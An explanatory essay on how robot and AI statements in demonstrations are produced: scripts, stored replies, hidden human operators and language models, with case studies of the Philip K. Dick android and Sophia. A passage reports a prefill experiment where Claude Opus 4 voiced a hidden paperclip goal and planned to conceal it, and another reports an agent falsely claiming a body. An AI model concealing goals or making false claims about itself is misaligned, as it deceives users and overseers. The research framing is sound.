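# Telling scripted from generated statements in AI demonstrations

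## How a machine's words can come about

Robots and AI systems often make statements about people when their owners demonstrate them, and recordings of the stranger statements can circulate for years. In a 2011 episode of the television series NOVA, an android built to look like the novelist Philip K. Dick answered a question about a machine uprising by saying "I'll keep you warm and safe in my people-zoo", according to The Daily Dot's *Sci-fi author's robotic clone plans to keep humans in a 'people zoo'*. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2023, a reporter asked the humanoid robot Ameca whether it would rebel against its creator. Fortune's *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people* (2023) quotes the reply, which included the words "My creator has been nothing but kind to me".

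A viewer deciding whether to be worried by the first clip or reassured by the second needs to know how the words were produced, which neither clip shows. Someone may have typed the line weeks earlier, or a hidden person may have spoken it into a microphone. A program may have composed it on the spot after its makers told it to be funny or friendly, and an editor may have kept the best of thirty takes.

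### Three questions in place of one

A machine can recite a script that a program wrote, so asking whether it was scripted does not always settle whether a person wrote its words. In October 2022 a robot called Ai-Da, presented as an artist and made to look like a woman, answered questions before a committee of the House of Lords. According to the transcript in the Communications and Digital Committee's *A creative future* (2022), its director, Aidan Meller, told members that an AI language model, a program that composes text, had produced the answers. He said he had asked for the questions in advance because instant answers would have been of lower quality. Fortune (2022) reported that the robot read out typos from a prepared script. So the robot recited fixed text, but on Meller's account no person wrote it. One member, Baroness Bull, saw a sort of self-awareness in how "immediately" the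 machine described its own deficiencies, although its makers had received her question beforehand.

A record of a statement's provenance answers three questions: who or what composed the words, what steered them (such as instructions, a persona, leading questions or earlier conversation), and what someone left out before the audience saw the result. In Ai-Da's case, a language model composed the words. The wording of the committee's questions steered them, as did the data on which her makers had trained the model, which Meller said gave the robot its particular way of speaking. The selection is unknown, because Meller did not tell the committee whether his team had produced several answers to each question and kept one.

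None of the three determines who is responsible for what a machine says. The committee's chair told Meller that, as Ai-Da's creator, he was ultimately responsible for the robot's statements, and a footnote to the transcript lists Ai-Da as his "proxy witness".

Selection is a separate question because choosing which answers to show can change the impression a machine makes without altering a word. The United Nations' video of the Geneva event, *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023), runs for three minutes and five seconds and contains six soundbites from four of the nine robots. It leaves out Ameca's answer about rebellion. Reporters in the room also sat through awkward pauses and some stilted or inconsistent replies, according to KSAT's *UN tech agency rolls out human-looking robots for questions* (2023). Such editing need not be dishonest, since all news editing is selective, but someone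 who saw only the video would overrate the robots.

### Words that people choose

The simplest source is a script, which people write before the event and the machine plays back unchanged each time it is cued. A speech that a Figure 03 humanoid gave at the White House in March 2026 may be a recent example. The robot thanked the first lady, described itself as "built for the United States of America" and, as Newsday (2026) reported, followed its "Welcome" with similar greetings in ten other languages. Newser's *Melania Trump Welcomes 'Humanoid Guest'* (2026) called the speech "carefully scripted". Because that description comes from a news site rather than the robot's maker, the speech was probably scripted, but this is not documented. When a script is confirmed, the words are evidence about whoever wrote them, not about what the machine would do on its own.

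Stored replies are a step more flexible. Writers prepare a large stock of lines, and a program matches a visitor's words against rules (a keyword, say, or a type of question) and plays the line that fits, perhaps with the visitor's name inserted. KSAT reported that Hanson Robotics describes Sophia, its best-known robot, as sometimes working this way. Although people wrote every line, a well-stocked system can seem to converse because the order of the lines depends on the visitor and nobody present knows which one will come next.

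A wizard is a hidden person who chooses a robot's words or movements while it interacts with others. The name comes from the Wizard of Oz study, an experiment in which participants interact with a machine that a wizard partly or wholly controls. The wizard sees and hears what is happening and replies live through the machine, so the robot can handle a joke or a remark about the weather as well as any person could. At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of the exchanges between guests and the company's Optimus robots, according to unnamed insiders in The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). Elon Musk, the chief executive, did not mention this in his webcast remarks. At least one robot did tell a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next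 big breakthrough*), a sentence that presumably came from the remote employee.

### Words that a language model composes

A generated statement is composed by a model during the exchange, without a person writing or choosing the words. Most such statements now come from language models, and how those models work affects what a viewer might conclude from the statements.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, comes to produce its words. Developers first train a program to predict how a piece of text continues, using books, news articles, code and web forums. To predict a story well, the program has to track what the story's characters believe and want, so it learns to continue text in the voice of many characters, or personas. Developers then give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have it fill in the Assistant's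 next turn. A second phase of training makes those turns more helpful and accurate and less harmful. On this view, a chatbot's user is dealing with a character, somewhat as a reader of a novel does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they also discuss a rival one in which the underlying model pursues its own ends and only plays the Assistant.

When someone asks such a system a question, the model receives the system prompt, then the conversation so far, and finally the new question. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator, the person or company that configures and runs the system. It may give the model a name, a job, a temperament and subjects to avoid, and the audience usually does not see it. In a robot, speech recognition turns the visitor's voice into text for the model, and a synthetic voice reads out the reply.

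From all this text the model calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is finished. Suppose the reply has reached "Robots and people will" and the model gives "work" a probability of 50 per cent and "fight" 1 per cent. Most runs will then go on to something about cooperation, but about one in a hundred will continue with "fight", and every later word in that run has to follow on from it. Operators can make unlikely words rarer or more common by adjusting a setting called the temperature. Because the words are drawn at random, the same model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing in the model has changed.

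A generated statement can still be shaped by its prompt. Marks and colleagues asked the model Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and they wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", and then with a plan to keep the conversation away from the subject. The model supplied the word "paperclips", but the planted half-sentence called for a secret goal, and a machine that turns everything into paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal, and more likely that the model drew on a familiar kind of fictional AI. Their interpretation relies on their own theory of personas, but it is hard to believe the alternative, that Claude has a real hidden ambition that happens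 to match the most famous example in the literature.

Ordinary questions also steer what a machine says. A month before Geneva, someone asked Ameca to imagine a "nightmare scenario" involving intelligent machines, and the robot's reply, as Fortune reported it, described robots able to control or manipulate people without their knowledge. Without the question, the reply sounds like a threat. Within weeks, the same robot's answers had provided material for both an alarming headline and a reassuring one, each in response to a question that invited it.

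A generated statement isn't necessarily sincere. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that promised to deliver to a customer in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie, though it had no body. Will Jackson, Ameca's creator, told Fortune that language models have no emotions and no intentions, good or bad, which would rule out sincerity altogether. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to speak of the beliefs and goals of the Assistant as a character. On either view, a fluent first-person sentence can be false, whether it is "I am very happy" or the people-zoo remark.

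An agent is a language model set up to take actions over many steps, such as posting online, with little supervision. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, define agent behaviour as goal-directed action that unfolds over time and adapts to feedback. So the input is larger and messier than in a single exchange: the operator's standing instructions, the results of the agent's earlier actions, and any text it encounters, including text by strangers and other agents. No person approves each post or message. An unattended agent may still be following instructions. For example, an operator who was asleep when an agent posted a manifesto may have asked it for manifestos the day before.

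### People posing as machines, and mixtures

The last source is a person who writes the words and passes them off as an AI's. This needs no robot or model, only an account labeled as an AI's, for instance on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. A wizard also speaks as a machine, but does so through an actual machine that the audience is facing.

A single performance can combine several of these sources. Before Ameca answered the question about rebellion, its eyes rolled to one side, which many viewers took for exasperation. Jackson told Fortune that OpenAI's GPT-3 model had composed the words, while his company had programmed the look. The model needed about two seconds to produce an answer, and the robot glanced up and to the left in the meantime so that people would not think it had frozen. According to The Star, the Optimus robots walked under AI control while people handled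 many of their conversations. On the Geneva panel, Ameca sat alongside a robot described as a "tele-operated android" in a caption in The Korea Times' *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans* (2023). The three questions therefore need to be asked separately about each robot on a stage, and about each of its sentences and gestures.

| Source of the words | Composition: who or what puts them together | Steering: what shapes them | Selection: what the audience may not see |
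|---|---|---|---|
| Script | People, before the event | The writers' purpose | Earlier drafts, failed playbacks |
| Stored replies chosen by rules | People write the lines; a program picks one | The matching rules and the visitor's wording | Questions that drew a line that did not fit |
| Wizard | A hidden person, live | The wizard's instructions and the conversation | Exchanges that went badly |
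| Language model following a persona | The model, at the time | System prompt, persona, questions, earlier conversation | Other answers to the same question |
| Agent running unattended | The model, over many steps | Standing instructions, and text the agent meets | The mass of dull output around one striking post |
| Person pretending to be an AI | That person | Whatever the person hopes to achieve | Attempts that nobody noticed |

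### Outputs, capabilities and dispositions

People repeat a robot's remark about humans because they take it as a sign of what the machine is like. What a model tends to do across a range of situations is called its disposition, or propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "systematic tendencies in model behaviour". A capability, by contrast, is what a model can do. Any language model that can write a villain's lines can produce the people-zoo speech, so one such speech shows very little about its disposition. A disposition to threaten people would produce threats in many different conversations, including ones where nobody had asked about uprisings.

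Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. They place a model at a point θ on a scale for some tendency, such as risk aversion, and give each test item a lower limit b<sub>l</sub> and an upper limit b<sub>u</sub>. The model is likely to succeed on the item if θ falls between the two:

$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply success falls away at the limits. In one of the paper's examples, a model that may prefer red to blue must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice; if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking does. A tendency can be too weak or too strong for the task, unlike a capability, where more never hurts. The estimate of θ is the value that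 best fits the whole pattern of successes and failures. One item hardly narrows it down, because a success leaves everything between the limits open and a failure could mean too much of the tendency or too little.

Measuring a disposition takes many questions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 propensities with 8,376 items, about 300 for each, spread over ten kinds of situation. An answer at a press conference is a response to only one item, usually a leading question.

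The measurements also depend on steering. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to move models from six families up and down the scales, and could measure how far each had moved. Their estimates from one set of tasks also predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, which is some reason to think that θ captures something real. But θ describes the model together with its instructions. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the prompts, roles and objectives and observing how the behaviour responds. A pattern that persists probably comes from the model itself rather than the set-up. They offer this as a framework and report no experiment of their own to test it. It also requires rewriting the instructions and asking again, which the audience at a demonstration seldom gets the chance to do.

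## Hidden human control in robot research

Researchers who use a wizard, a hidden human who controls the robot, are supposed to report how they did it. Readers of their papers can therefore often find out who chose the robot's words, which the audience at a demonstration rarely can. The papers also show how a wizard works in practice and how much a reader needs to know to interpret what the robot says.

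Researchers usually use a wizard because the machine does not exist yet. In 2012, for example, Poschmann and co-workers tested a museum guide robot with a person at a laptop in place of speech recognition. The operator saw and heard visitors through the robot and picked answers from a set of prepared phrases, so the team could watch people talk to a robot guide before it had software that could understand them. Pettersson and Wik, who survey the method in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (2014), describe this experiment and give a reason for secrecy. People testing a paper mock-up, where an experimenter swaps the sheets each time they tap a drawn button, may not act normally because the "system" so obviously depends on the person beside them. They behave more as they would in real use if they believe the machine works.

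### From a calendar program to talking robots

J. F. Kelley named the Wizard of Oz method in 1983, after the man behind the screen in L. Frank Baum's novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Kelley was developing a calendar program that would accept requests in ordinary language, and in the early stages a person did the work the program could not. This help was meant to be temporary, and according to *Wizard of Oz* (Manavi, Carros and colleagues, 2025), it continued until the program could work without it, with an accuracy of up to 97 per cent.

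Pettersson and Wik trace similar experiments back to 1971. In an experiment from the same year as Kelley's, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz simulated a typewriter that took dictation. A hidden typist wrote down what people said, and the system replaced every word outside a fixed dictionary with a row of X's. The researchers did this because the planned machine would not have understood those words, even though the typist did. Fraser and Gilbert's *Simulating speech systems* (1991) dealt with machines that listen and talk, and later reviewers used criteria from it to judge wizarded experiments.

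Some projects still treat the wizard as temporary. Mavrikis and Gutierrez-Santos, whose work Pettersson and Wik describe, developed teaching software by starting with a teacher who could see the pupil and improvise freely. In each round they narrowed what the teacher could perceive and say, until the job was simple enough for a program. In much robot research, though, nobody plans to replace the wizard during the project. The researchers study how people behave around a robot, and the wizard makes the robot behave as the experiment requires.

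Hidden human control can include making the robot fail. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a street robot with two hidden operators, called wizards. One drove it, while the other listened to passers-by over a video call and chose phrases for a screen inside the robot. One phrase was "Sorry, I don't understand," which a wizard could select even after understanding every word. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of a robot that fetches medical supplies, the wizard's control panel had buttons for staging failures, including failures of speech and comprehension. Each participant went through five trials, four of them with a planned failure.

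### A free cookie from a robot

In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) tested whether people become suspicious when a robot is too generous. They placed a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, on a table in university buildings in New Zealand, with a tub of cookies in one hand. The robot called out to people walking past that it had some cookies left over from eating with its friends, and offered them one. It also told some of them, "I'll pay you 2 dollars if you eat it."

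The wizard was the main researcher. He sat at another table several metres away with his back to the robot, looking like a student at work. His laptop showed live pictures from the cameras in the robot's head, and he was close enough to hear what people said to it. He followed the same script for everyone, double-clicking a box in the robot's control program to start each line or gesture. A touch sensor in the robot's hand automatically triggered one reply, a thank-you when somebody took the coin.

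The wizard had instructions to start each box as fast as he would have acted in person, and he had practised in a pilot study. If he made a mistake, the team either excluded that participant from the data or noted the error.

Passers-by knew none of this and had not agreed to be in a study. The team kept moving the robot so that regular visitors to a building would not guess. Once someone had accepted or refused, student volunteers explained that it was a psychology experiment. People could withdraw without giving back what they had received. Those who stayed in explained their choice and gave their age, gender and field of study.

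When the robot offered a cookie, the odds that someone would accept were 3.6 times higher if no money came with it. This suggests that people looked for a catch in a machine's offer much as they would in a stranger's. The speech about friends, however, is not evidence about the Nao. A young man made the same speech in another part of the experiment, and it could have been true of him.

### What the papers leave out

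Lebrun and colleagues were following guidelines from Riek's (2012) review, *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (human-robot interaction), which examined 54 experiments published from 2001 to 2011 in the field's main outlets. The wizard handled speech in 72.2 per cent of the experiments and non-verbal behaviour in 48.1 per cent. Because all 54 experiments used a wizard, these figures do not show how common wizards were.

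Riek found that 90.7 per cent of the experiments constrained what the wizard could produce, for instance with a fixed list of replies, but only 11 per cent constrained what the wizard could recognise. A wizard with twenty permitted phrases still uses a human understanding of accents, jokes and unfinished sentences to choose among them, so the robot appears to understand far more than its stock of lines would suggest. Of the experiments, 3.7 per cent (two of the 54) reported measuring wizard error, and 5.4 per cent reported training the wizard beforehand. About a quarter (24.1 per cent) used the method over repeated rounds of design, as Kelley had.

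Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, cite the 3.7 per cent as the share of studies with deliberate errors, which is not what Riek's abstract reports. Their own experiment is a good reason to care about both kinds of error. They asked ten design students to imitate an image-recognition system that was right half the time, and then 70 per cent of the time. The students came fairly close, averaging 59 and 69 per cent, but they confused ingredients that a person might confuse and almost never chose an absurd answer, as real systems sometimes do. They were also more "confident" when they were right. The sample is small, but researchers who use a wizard to study how people cope with a faulty machine are probably showing them faults unlike a real machine's.

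Riek proposed 23 questions for papers to answer, and Pettersson and Wik reproduce all of them. The list doesn't include a reason for each question, so the reasons in the right-hand column below are inferred from what a reader would learn from each answer.

| Part of the study | Riek's question | What an answer helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | How many robots? | That several machines behaved differently |
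| | What kind? | That people reacted to its looks, not its words |
| | Which parts were autonomous, and which did the wizard control? | That a skill credited to the robot was the wizard's |
| | What could the robot do? | That the scene required abilities it lacks |
| | What did the researchers expect of the robot? | That they decided afterwards what it was meant to show |
| User | How many people, in total and per trial? | That one or two people account for the result |
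| | Who were they, and how did the researchers find them? | That they were all robot enthusiasts |
| | What instructions did they get? | That the instructions prompted the reaction |
| | What did the researchers expect of them? | That the researchers went looking for any effect at all |
| | Was the simulation convincing? | That people saw through it and played along |
| | What did they expect of the robot, before and after? | That they arrived with the belief they left with |
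| Wizard | How many wizards? | That the robot's manner changed with the wizard |
| | Who were they? | That a gifted performer made the robot charming |
| | Did they know the hypothesis? | That they nudged people towards it |
| | What could they produce, and under what controls? | That they made up the words |
| | What could they recognise, and under what controls? | That the replies depended on human understanding |
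| | How did the researchers control for error, deliberate or accidental? | That a wizard's slip passed for the robot's |
| | How much training did they have? | That a beginner caused the awkward pauses |
| General | Where did it take place? | That the setting explains the reaction |
| | What stayed constant, and how? | That noise or bystanders varied between people |
| | What scenarios? | That the topic drew out the remark |
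| | Was it part of a repeated design process? | That earlier rounds had already polished the lines |
| | Does the paper discuss the method's limits? | That its authors mistook the wizard's abilities for the robot's |

*Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the details on this list for an experiment without speech, in which a robot arm seemed to follow its user's gaze. Twenty-four people in a laboratory looked at objects such as a bottle or a light switch, and the arm carried out the matching task. An experimenter two metres behind them controlled the arm by watching their gaze on a monitor and starting one of several hard-coded movements. The arm reacted within one to five seconds. The experimenter knew the hypothesis and made one error, after which the team repeated the session with someone new.

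The most important detail, given under training, is that the wizard knew in advance the order in which each person would do the tasks. The arm's correct choices are therefore not evidence that software could have worked out the task from the person's gaze. Other entries are less useful, such as the laboratory study's entry under "convincing simulation", which is only "Yes".

Many papers still do not make clear what the wizard could perceive. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (2026) reports that for many of the wizard systems it reviews, it was unclear whether the wizard saw through the robot's camera or had a view of the whole room.

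### What changes when the wizard can hear

Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, measured how much the wizard's equipment affects a conversation. Five people who had never controlled a robot each acted as wizard for five users. Each user had three five-minute conversations, for a total of 75, about ethical dilemmas such as whether courts should have robot judges. The robot was a Furhat, a head with a face projected onto a mask.

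In the first set-up, the wizard saw video from a fixed camera and read an automatic transcript of the user's speech. The wizard replied by pressing one of up to fourteen buttons, which made a synthetic voice speak a prepared line. Four of the buttons changed as the conversation went on, and the other ten stayed the same, for things like agreeing, disagreeing or asking the user to elaborate. The wizard could also type new sentences if it did not take too long. The second set-up was identical except that the wizard could hear the user. In the third, the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset and talked freely, and the robot relayed the wizard's own voice and facial expressions.

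| | Buttons, transcript only | Buttons, live sound | Headset, free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before the robot replied | 6.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| User's total speaking time | 93 s | 106 s | 123 s |
| Robot's total speaking time | 87 s | 111 s | 78 s |
| Chance of the robot interrupting, per change of speaker | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Users' rating of its intelligence (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

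The first two columns give the most informative comparison because the wizards had the same lines in both, and the only difference was whether they could hear. With sound, replies came four seconds sooner and users thought the robot was more intelligent. This illustrates Riek's point about recognition, since the reply menu alone does not determine how clever a wizarded robot appears. The headset results are harder to interpret because the voice, the face and the freedom to improvise all changed together. The sample was also small, with five wizards who each had an hour's practice.

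Between conversations, the experimenters told users that they were switching the robot to a different system. They revealed the wizard, the hidden human operator, only at the end, when users could meet this person. By then, 42 per cent of users had suspected that a person controlled the headset version, many because of the voice.

Miniota and colleagues prepared the lines by having ChatGPT draft arguments for and against each position, then revising them by hand. They used another model, Gemini, to place smiles, nods and frowns in the script. So when the Furhat gave an opinion on robot judges, a language model had probably written much of the sentence, researchers had edited it, and the wizard had decided when to play it.

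### Language models in the wizard's place

Some researchers still use a wizard in studies of robots with language models, even though these models can hold a conversation. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 robot studies from 2021 to 2025 that used such models. It classed 46 as fully autonomous, 37 as semi-autonomous and three as teleoperated, meaning that a person controlled the robot directly. Eight of the 86 used a wizard. The review left out studies without a language model, so its figures don't show how many researchers have stopped using wizards.

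The labels also leave out a good deal about what people and models each did. Two of the eight wizard studies appear in the fully autonomous group. One is a three-year project with people living with dementia that began with a wizard and moved to a GPT model. In some of the semi-autonomous studies, people stepped in when the conversation broke down or chose which of the model's material to use. In one of the teleoperated studies, an experimenter could approve the model's replies before the robot spoke them, so saying only that "the robot runs on GPT" would omit the person's role.

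Some researchers now use a model as the wizard, in place of a hidden human operator. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Rosén and co-workers that used GPT-3 to keep a human actor's expectations out of the experiment. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) argues for using models because human wizards are too expensive for very large studies. It describes having models conduct persuasive conversations, and it recommends estimating, before any participants are involved, how a model is likely to fail.

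Riek's questions apply almost unchanged when the wizard is a model. The model's input, whether live sound or an error-filled transcript, corresponds to what a human wizard could recognise, and its system prompt corresponds to the wizard's instructions. In the persuasion study, the prompt told the model to persuade, so a pushy reply would be weak evidence of how it behaves without that instruction. Wang and colleagues found that studies using models as a research tool in this way often lacked rigorous evaluation. Yet a model should be easier to report on than a person, because another team can rerun it as often as it likes if the paper gives the version, prompt and settings.

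### The dispute over deceiving participants

In *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field*, Rosén, Billing and colleagues (2021) point out that deceiving participants may breach a duty to them whether or not it harms anyone. They add that people who have met a robot secretly controlled by a person may expect the same abilities from the next robot, and lose trust when it disappoints them. They found no standard practice for dealing with this problem. They also warn that even participants who know about the human operator can be misled if researchers talk loosely about what the robot "sees".

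Defenders of hiding the human operator, or "wizard", reply that some questions can't be studied if participants know a person is in control, and that debriefing them afterwards makes up for the deception. The first argument holds for an experiment like the cookie study, because people who knew that a researcher was making the offer would have been suspicious of him rather than the robot. It is weaker for experiments on ordinary conversation. Manavi and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no significant change in people's behaviour whether or not there was a wizard. If that holds generally, many researchers don't need to hide the wizard.

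Debriefing works for the people it reaches. In *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), as in Miniota's experiment, participants had volunteered and learned at the end that a human had been in control. Passers-by are harder to debrief. One person in the cookie study ran away on seeing the experimenter approach, presumably without learning what the offer was for. Debriefing also doesn't reach people who later see a video of the robot.

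Manavi and colleagues prefer to be open about human control during the session. They have worked with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in German care homes since 2017. A researcher can use a web page to type a sentence for the robot to say or to select one of about twenty prepared phrases. The researchers like to sit in the same room, where residents and staff can watch them type. They consider a human operator, or "wizard", more acceptable when people know and trust the researchers, when the wizard only fills occasional gaps, and when the setting is research rather than a finished product.

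Their own experience shows how easily the last condition can be broken. They built the page in 2017 as a stopgap for basic control of the robot, but later, they write, often used the wizard "to impress older adults in the care home" and show them the robot's fun side. People went on talking to the robot and even came to like it, which the researchers worry was manipulation. They say they have always been open with the care homes about their methods, but also that they disclosed the wizard "in most cases" and sometimes needed one unexpectedly, for example when Pepper could not make out a small girl's voice. A resident's delight, which an experiment would have treated as a result to explain, was now the purpose, so the research method had become a demonstration without any change to the robot or the web page.

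### What wizarded speech is evidence of

A conversation with a wizard-controlled robot is evidence of how people respond. The people in these studies did refuse the cookie, talk for longer or feel understood, and a designer can use those responses to decide what a future robot should do. The reporting items matter because the results apply to a robot with that particular wizard, those lines and that view of the room. People may respond differently to a robot that takes seven seconds to answer than to one that takes two.

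A conversation secretly controlled by a human operator, or "wizard", shows nothing about what the machine tends to say, however many times researchers repeat it. In a 2010 experiment that Pettersson and Wik describe, Webb and colleagues had a wizard score the mood of what users typed and answer according to a strategy, "empathy" or "positivity", that the researchers fixed for each session. A user in an empathy session might have concluded that the machine was kind, and a hundred such sessions would have made this look like a stable disposition. They would have reflected only the wizard and whoever wrote the guidelines, whereas repeating a question to a language model shows how the model tends to answer under its instructions.

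Robots can, however, learn from the wizard's choices. Miniota and colleagues list several projects that trained robots on records of what wizards had done, and in one of them the trained robot went on to play successfully with children by itself. Such a robot may well have picked up its wizard's habits, but the evidence for that would be in the sessions it ran alone.

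## Where the words came from in famous android demonstrations

When a robot speaks on television, viewers aren't told where its words came from. Anyone who wants to know has to piece the answer together from technical papers, company web pages and remarks to journalists. For the robots of Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, there is also a long essay by one of the people who wrote their lines. These sources are enough to name the writer of some android speeches, but not of the two most alarming remarks.

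### The Philip K. Dick android and its "people zoo"

The android's remark on NOVA in 2011 answered a question about whether robots would take over the world. Electric Literature's *Philip K. Dick Robot Will “Keep You Warm and Safe in My People Zoo”* and Emerj's *Screw Electric Sheep! Androids Dream of People Zoos* both paraphrase the question but give more of the reply. The android remarked on "the big questions cooking today", promised to remember its friends, and said it would be nice to the interviewer "even if I evolve into Terminator". It then said it would keep the interviewer in its people zoo, where it could watch them for old times' sake.

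Hanson Robotics built two Dick androids, so it is easy to confuse this robot's software with that of the earlier one. David Hanson, the company's founder, made the first with a programmer, Andrew Olney, and showed it at a technology fair in Chicago in June 2005. Visitors found it on a sofa in a soundproofed room, and a screen outside relayed the conversations, according to Slice of SciFi's *Sci-Fi to Sci-Fact* (2005).

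One visitor, writing on ibiblio, an online archive, described three layers in its conversation:

- **Stored answers.** When someone asked for its favourite colour, the android said "Green."
- **An interviewer in the style of ELIZA**, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by turning people's remarks back into questions. When someone asked what it thought about the President, the android asked which President they had in mind.
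- **New sentences built from Dick's writings.** When someone asked where they were, the android looked around and said that this appeared to be its living room, though it could be a simulacrum. "But why would the authorities bother?"

In *Upending the Uncanny Valley*, Hanson, Olney and colleagues explain how the program chose among its answers. They gave it Dick's fourteen most important works, four volumes of his letters, four biographies containing interviews, and fifteen interviews, speeches and short stories. The program then applied latent semantic analysis, which turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector, based on the passages where it tends to occur. Words from similar contexts get similar vectors, and a whole question gets a vector too.

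If the question's vector was very short, which roughly means that the program had found little in it to go on, a simple chatbot took over. Otherwise the program searched Dick's past interviews for the closest material. It measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here q is the visitor's question and p is a stored passage. A value near 1 means the two are about similar things, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The program fetched twenty of Dick's past replies, estimated how likely each was to be acceptable, and returned the one with the highest estimate. If the reply seemed to stop too soon, the program extended it.

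On this description, much of the android's "new" speech was Dick's own, cut up and rejoined. Hanson and colleagues considered whether to reuse whole paragraphs, sentences or phrases. They had to balance how coherent a reply was against how well it fitted the conversation. It is also uncertain whether the living-room reply came from this layer. A visitor could not see which part of the program produced a reply, and the line fits a robot on a sofa so well that someone may have written it for the occasion.

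People certainly wrote some of the android's lines. Thomas Riccio, a theatre director whom Hanson recruited to write personalities for his robots, describes the work in *Sophia Robot* (2021). He adapted Dick's prose into dialogue, which the software retrieved by searching for keywords. He also wrote lines to cover for the software when it could not interpret what a visitor said, such as "How do I know you are what you say you are?" This line was an error message that a visitor would have taken for Dick's famous paranoia.

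Other failures were harder to disguise. The android sometimes babbled on, so the team built a kill switch, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *How to Build an Android*, a book about the project. Hanson and colleagues list a keypad among the android's inputs, next to speech recognition and face tracking, without saying what it was for. It may have been for typing in questions that the microphone had missed, but a keypad could also let a person influence the conversation.

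Hanson lost this android's head on a flight in late 2005. According to Hanson Robotics' *Philip K Dick*, the company developed a replacement in 2011 with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO. This second android made the remark about the zoo, and its makers published far less about how it talked. In their announcement, quoted in Total Dickhead's *We Can Re-Build You* (2011), they called it "smarter and more sophisticated than ever". The company's page on the robot mentions computer vision and 36 motors, but no dialogue software. In *The Second (Android) Coming of Philip K. Dick*, Evans reported that the new android had "a completely different machine intelligence", but did not describe it.

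Emerj's claim that the android used latent semantic analysis to answer unexpected questions may refer to the first android's software. The Daily Dot quoted Hanson Robotics' website as saying that the android adapted Dick's words and life history "to generate new ideas during conversation with people".

The word "Terminator" is a reason to doubt that Dick's words were the only source, since he died in 1982 and the film came out in 1984. The interviewer may have mentioned the film, but the wording of the question is missing, so this can't be checked. The program may have found the word online, since Emerj also reports that the android had some connection to the internet, or a writer may have added it.

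A human writer seems the most likely source of the android's reply. Emerj thought the promises of friendship and loyalty sounded scripted. The reply stays coherent for several sentences, whereas *I, Philip* (2012), an ABC News story, reported "many confusing exchanges" in conversation with the rebuilt android. The reply's opening would also suit any serious question. The company's writers had made this kind of joke before. In 2008, Riccio and Hanson wrote a stored answer for another robot, Bina48, to a question about what happens when it sees a human face. The answer included "I'm going to take over the world someday".

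None of this proves that a person wrote the zoo remark. A log of the session or a copy of the android's stored lines would show whether one did, but neither seems to be public. It is also unknown how many questions the crew asked before getting this answer. The episode is probably PBS's *What's The Next Big Thing?*, which is no longer available to stream, so most people know the exchange only as a clip.

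### Sophia: "OK, I will destroy humans"

In March 2016, CNBC filmed Hanson talking to Sophia, a new robot with a woman's face. The exchange is in the subtitles on VoiceTube, a site for language learners. Hanson asked, "Do you want to destroy humans?" and immediately added, "Please say no." The robot answered, "Okay, I will destroy humans." Hanson said he took it back. He had asked the question as a joke, according to Global News' *Meet Sophia, the human-like robot that wants to be your friend*.

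As the story spread, Sophia's odd "okay" to its maker's joke turned into a wish that the robot had told to reporters. Digital Trends' *'I will destroy all humans,' Audrey Hepburn-inspired robot tells its creator* left out "Please say no" and added the word "all" to both the question and the answer. It also placed the zoo remark "in September", when the old clip had merely resurfaced. The journalist Edwards (2017) mentioned that Sophia's creator had prodded it, but a photo caption in the same article reported the robot as saying that it "wanted to kill all humans". By 2018, Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* placed the threat in "conversations with journalists".

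Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, described Sophia's software in 2018, two years after the clip. Riccio quotes his account of three modes:

- a "timeline editor", which plays speeches that people have written, and sometimes answers to questions that a journalist has sent in advance;
- a chatbot that picks from a large stock of "templated responses", and occasionally takes a reply from an online source or generates one partly at random;
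- OpenCog, an experimental system meant as a step towards general intelligence, which was still mostly in research.

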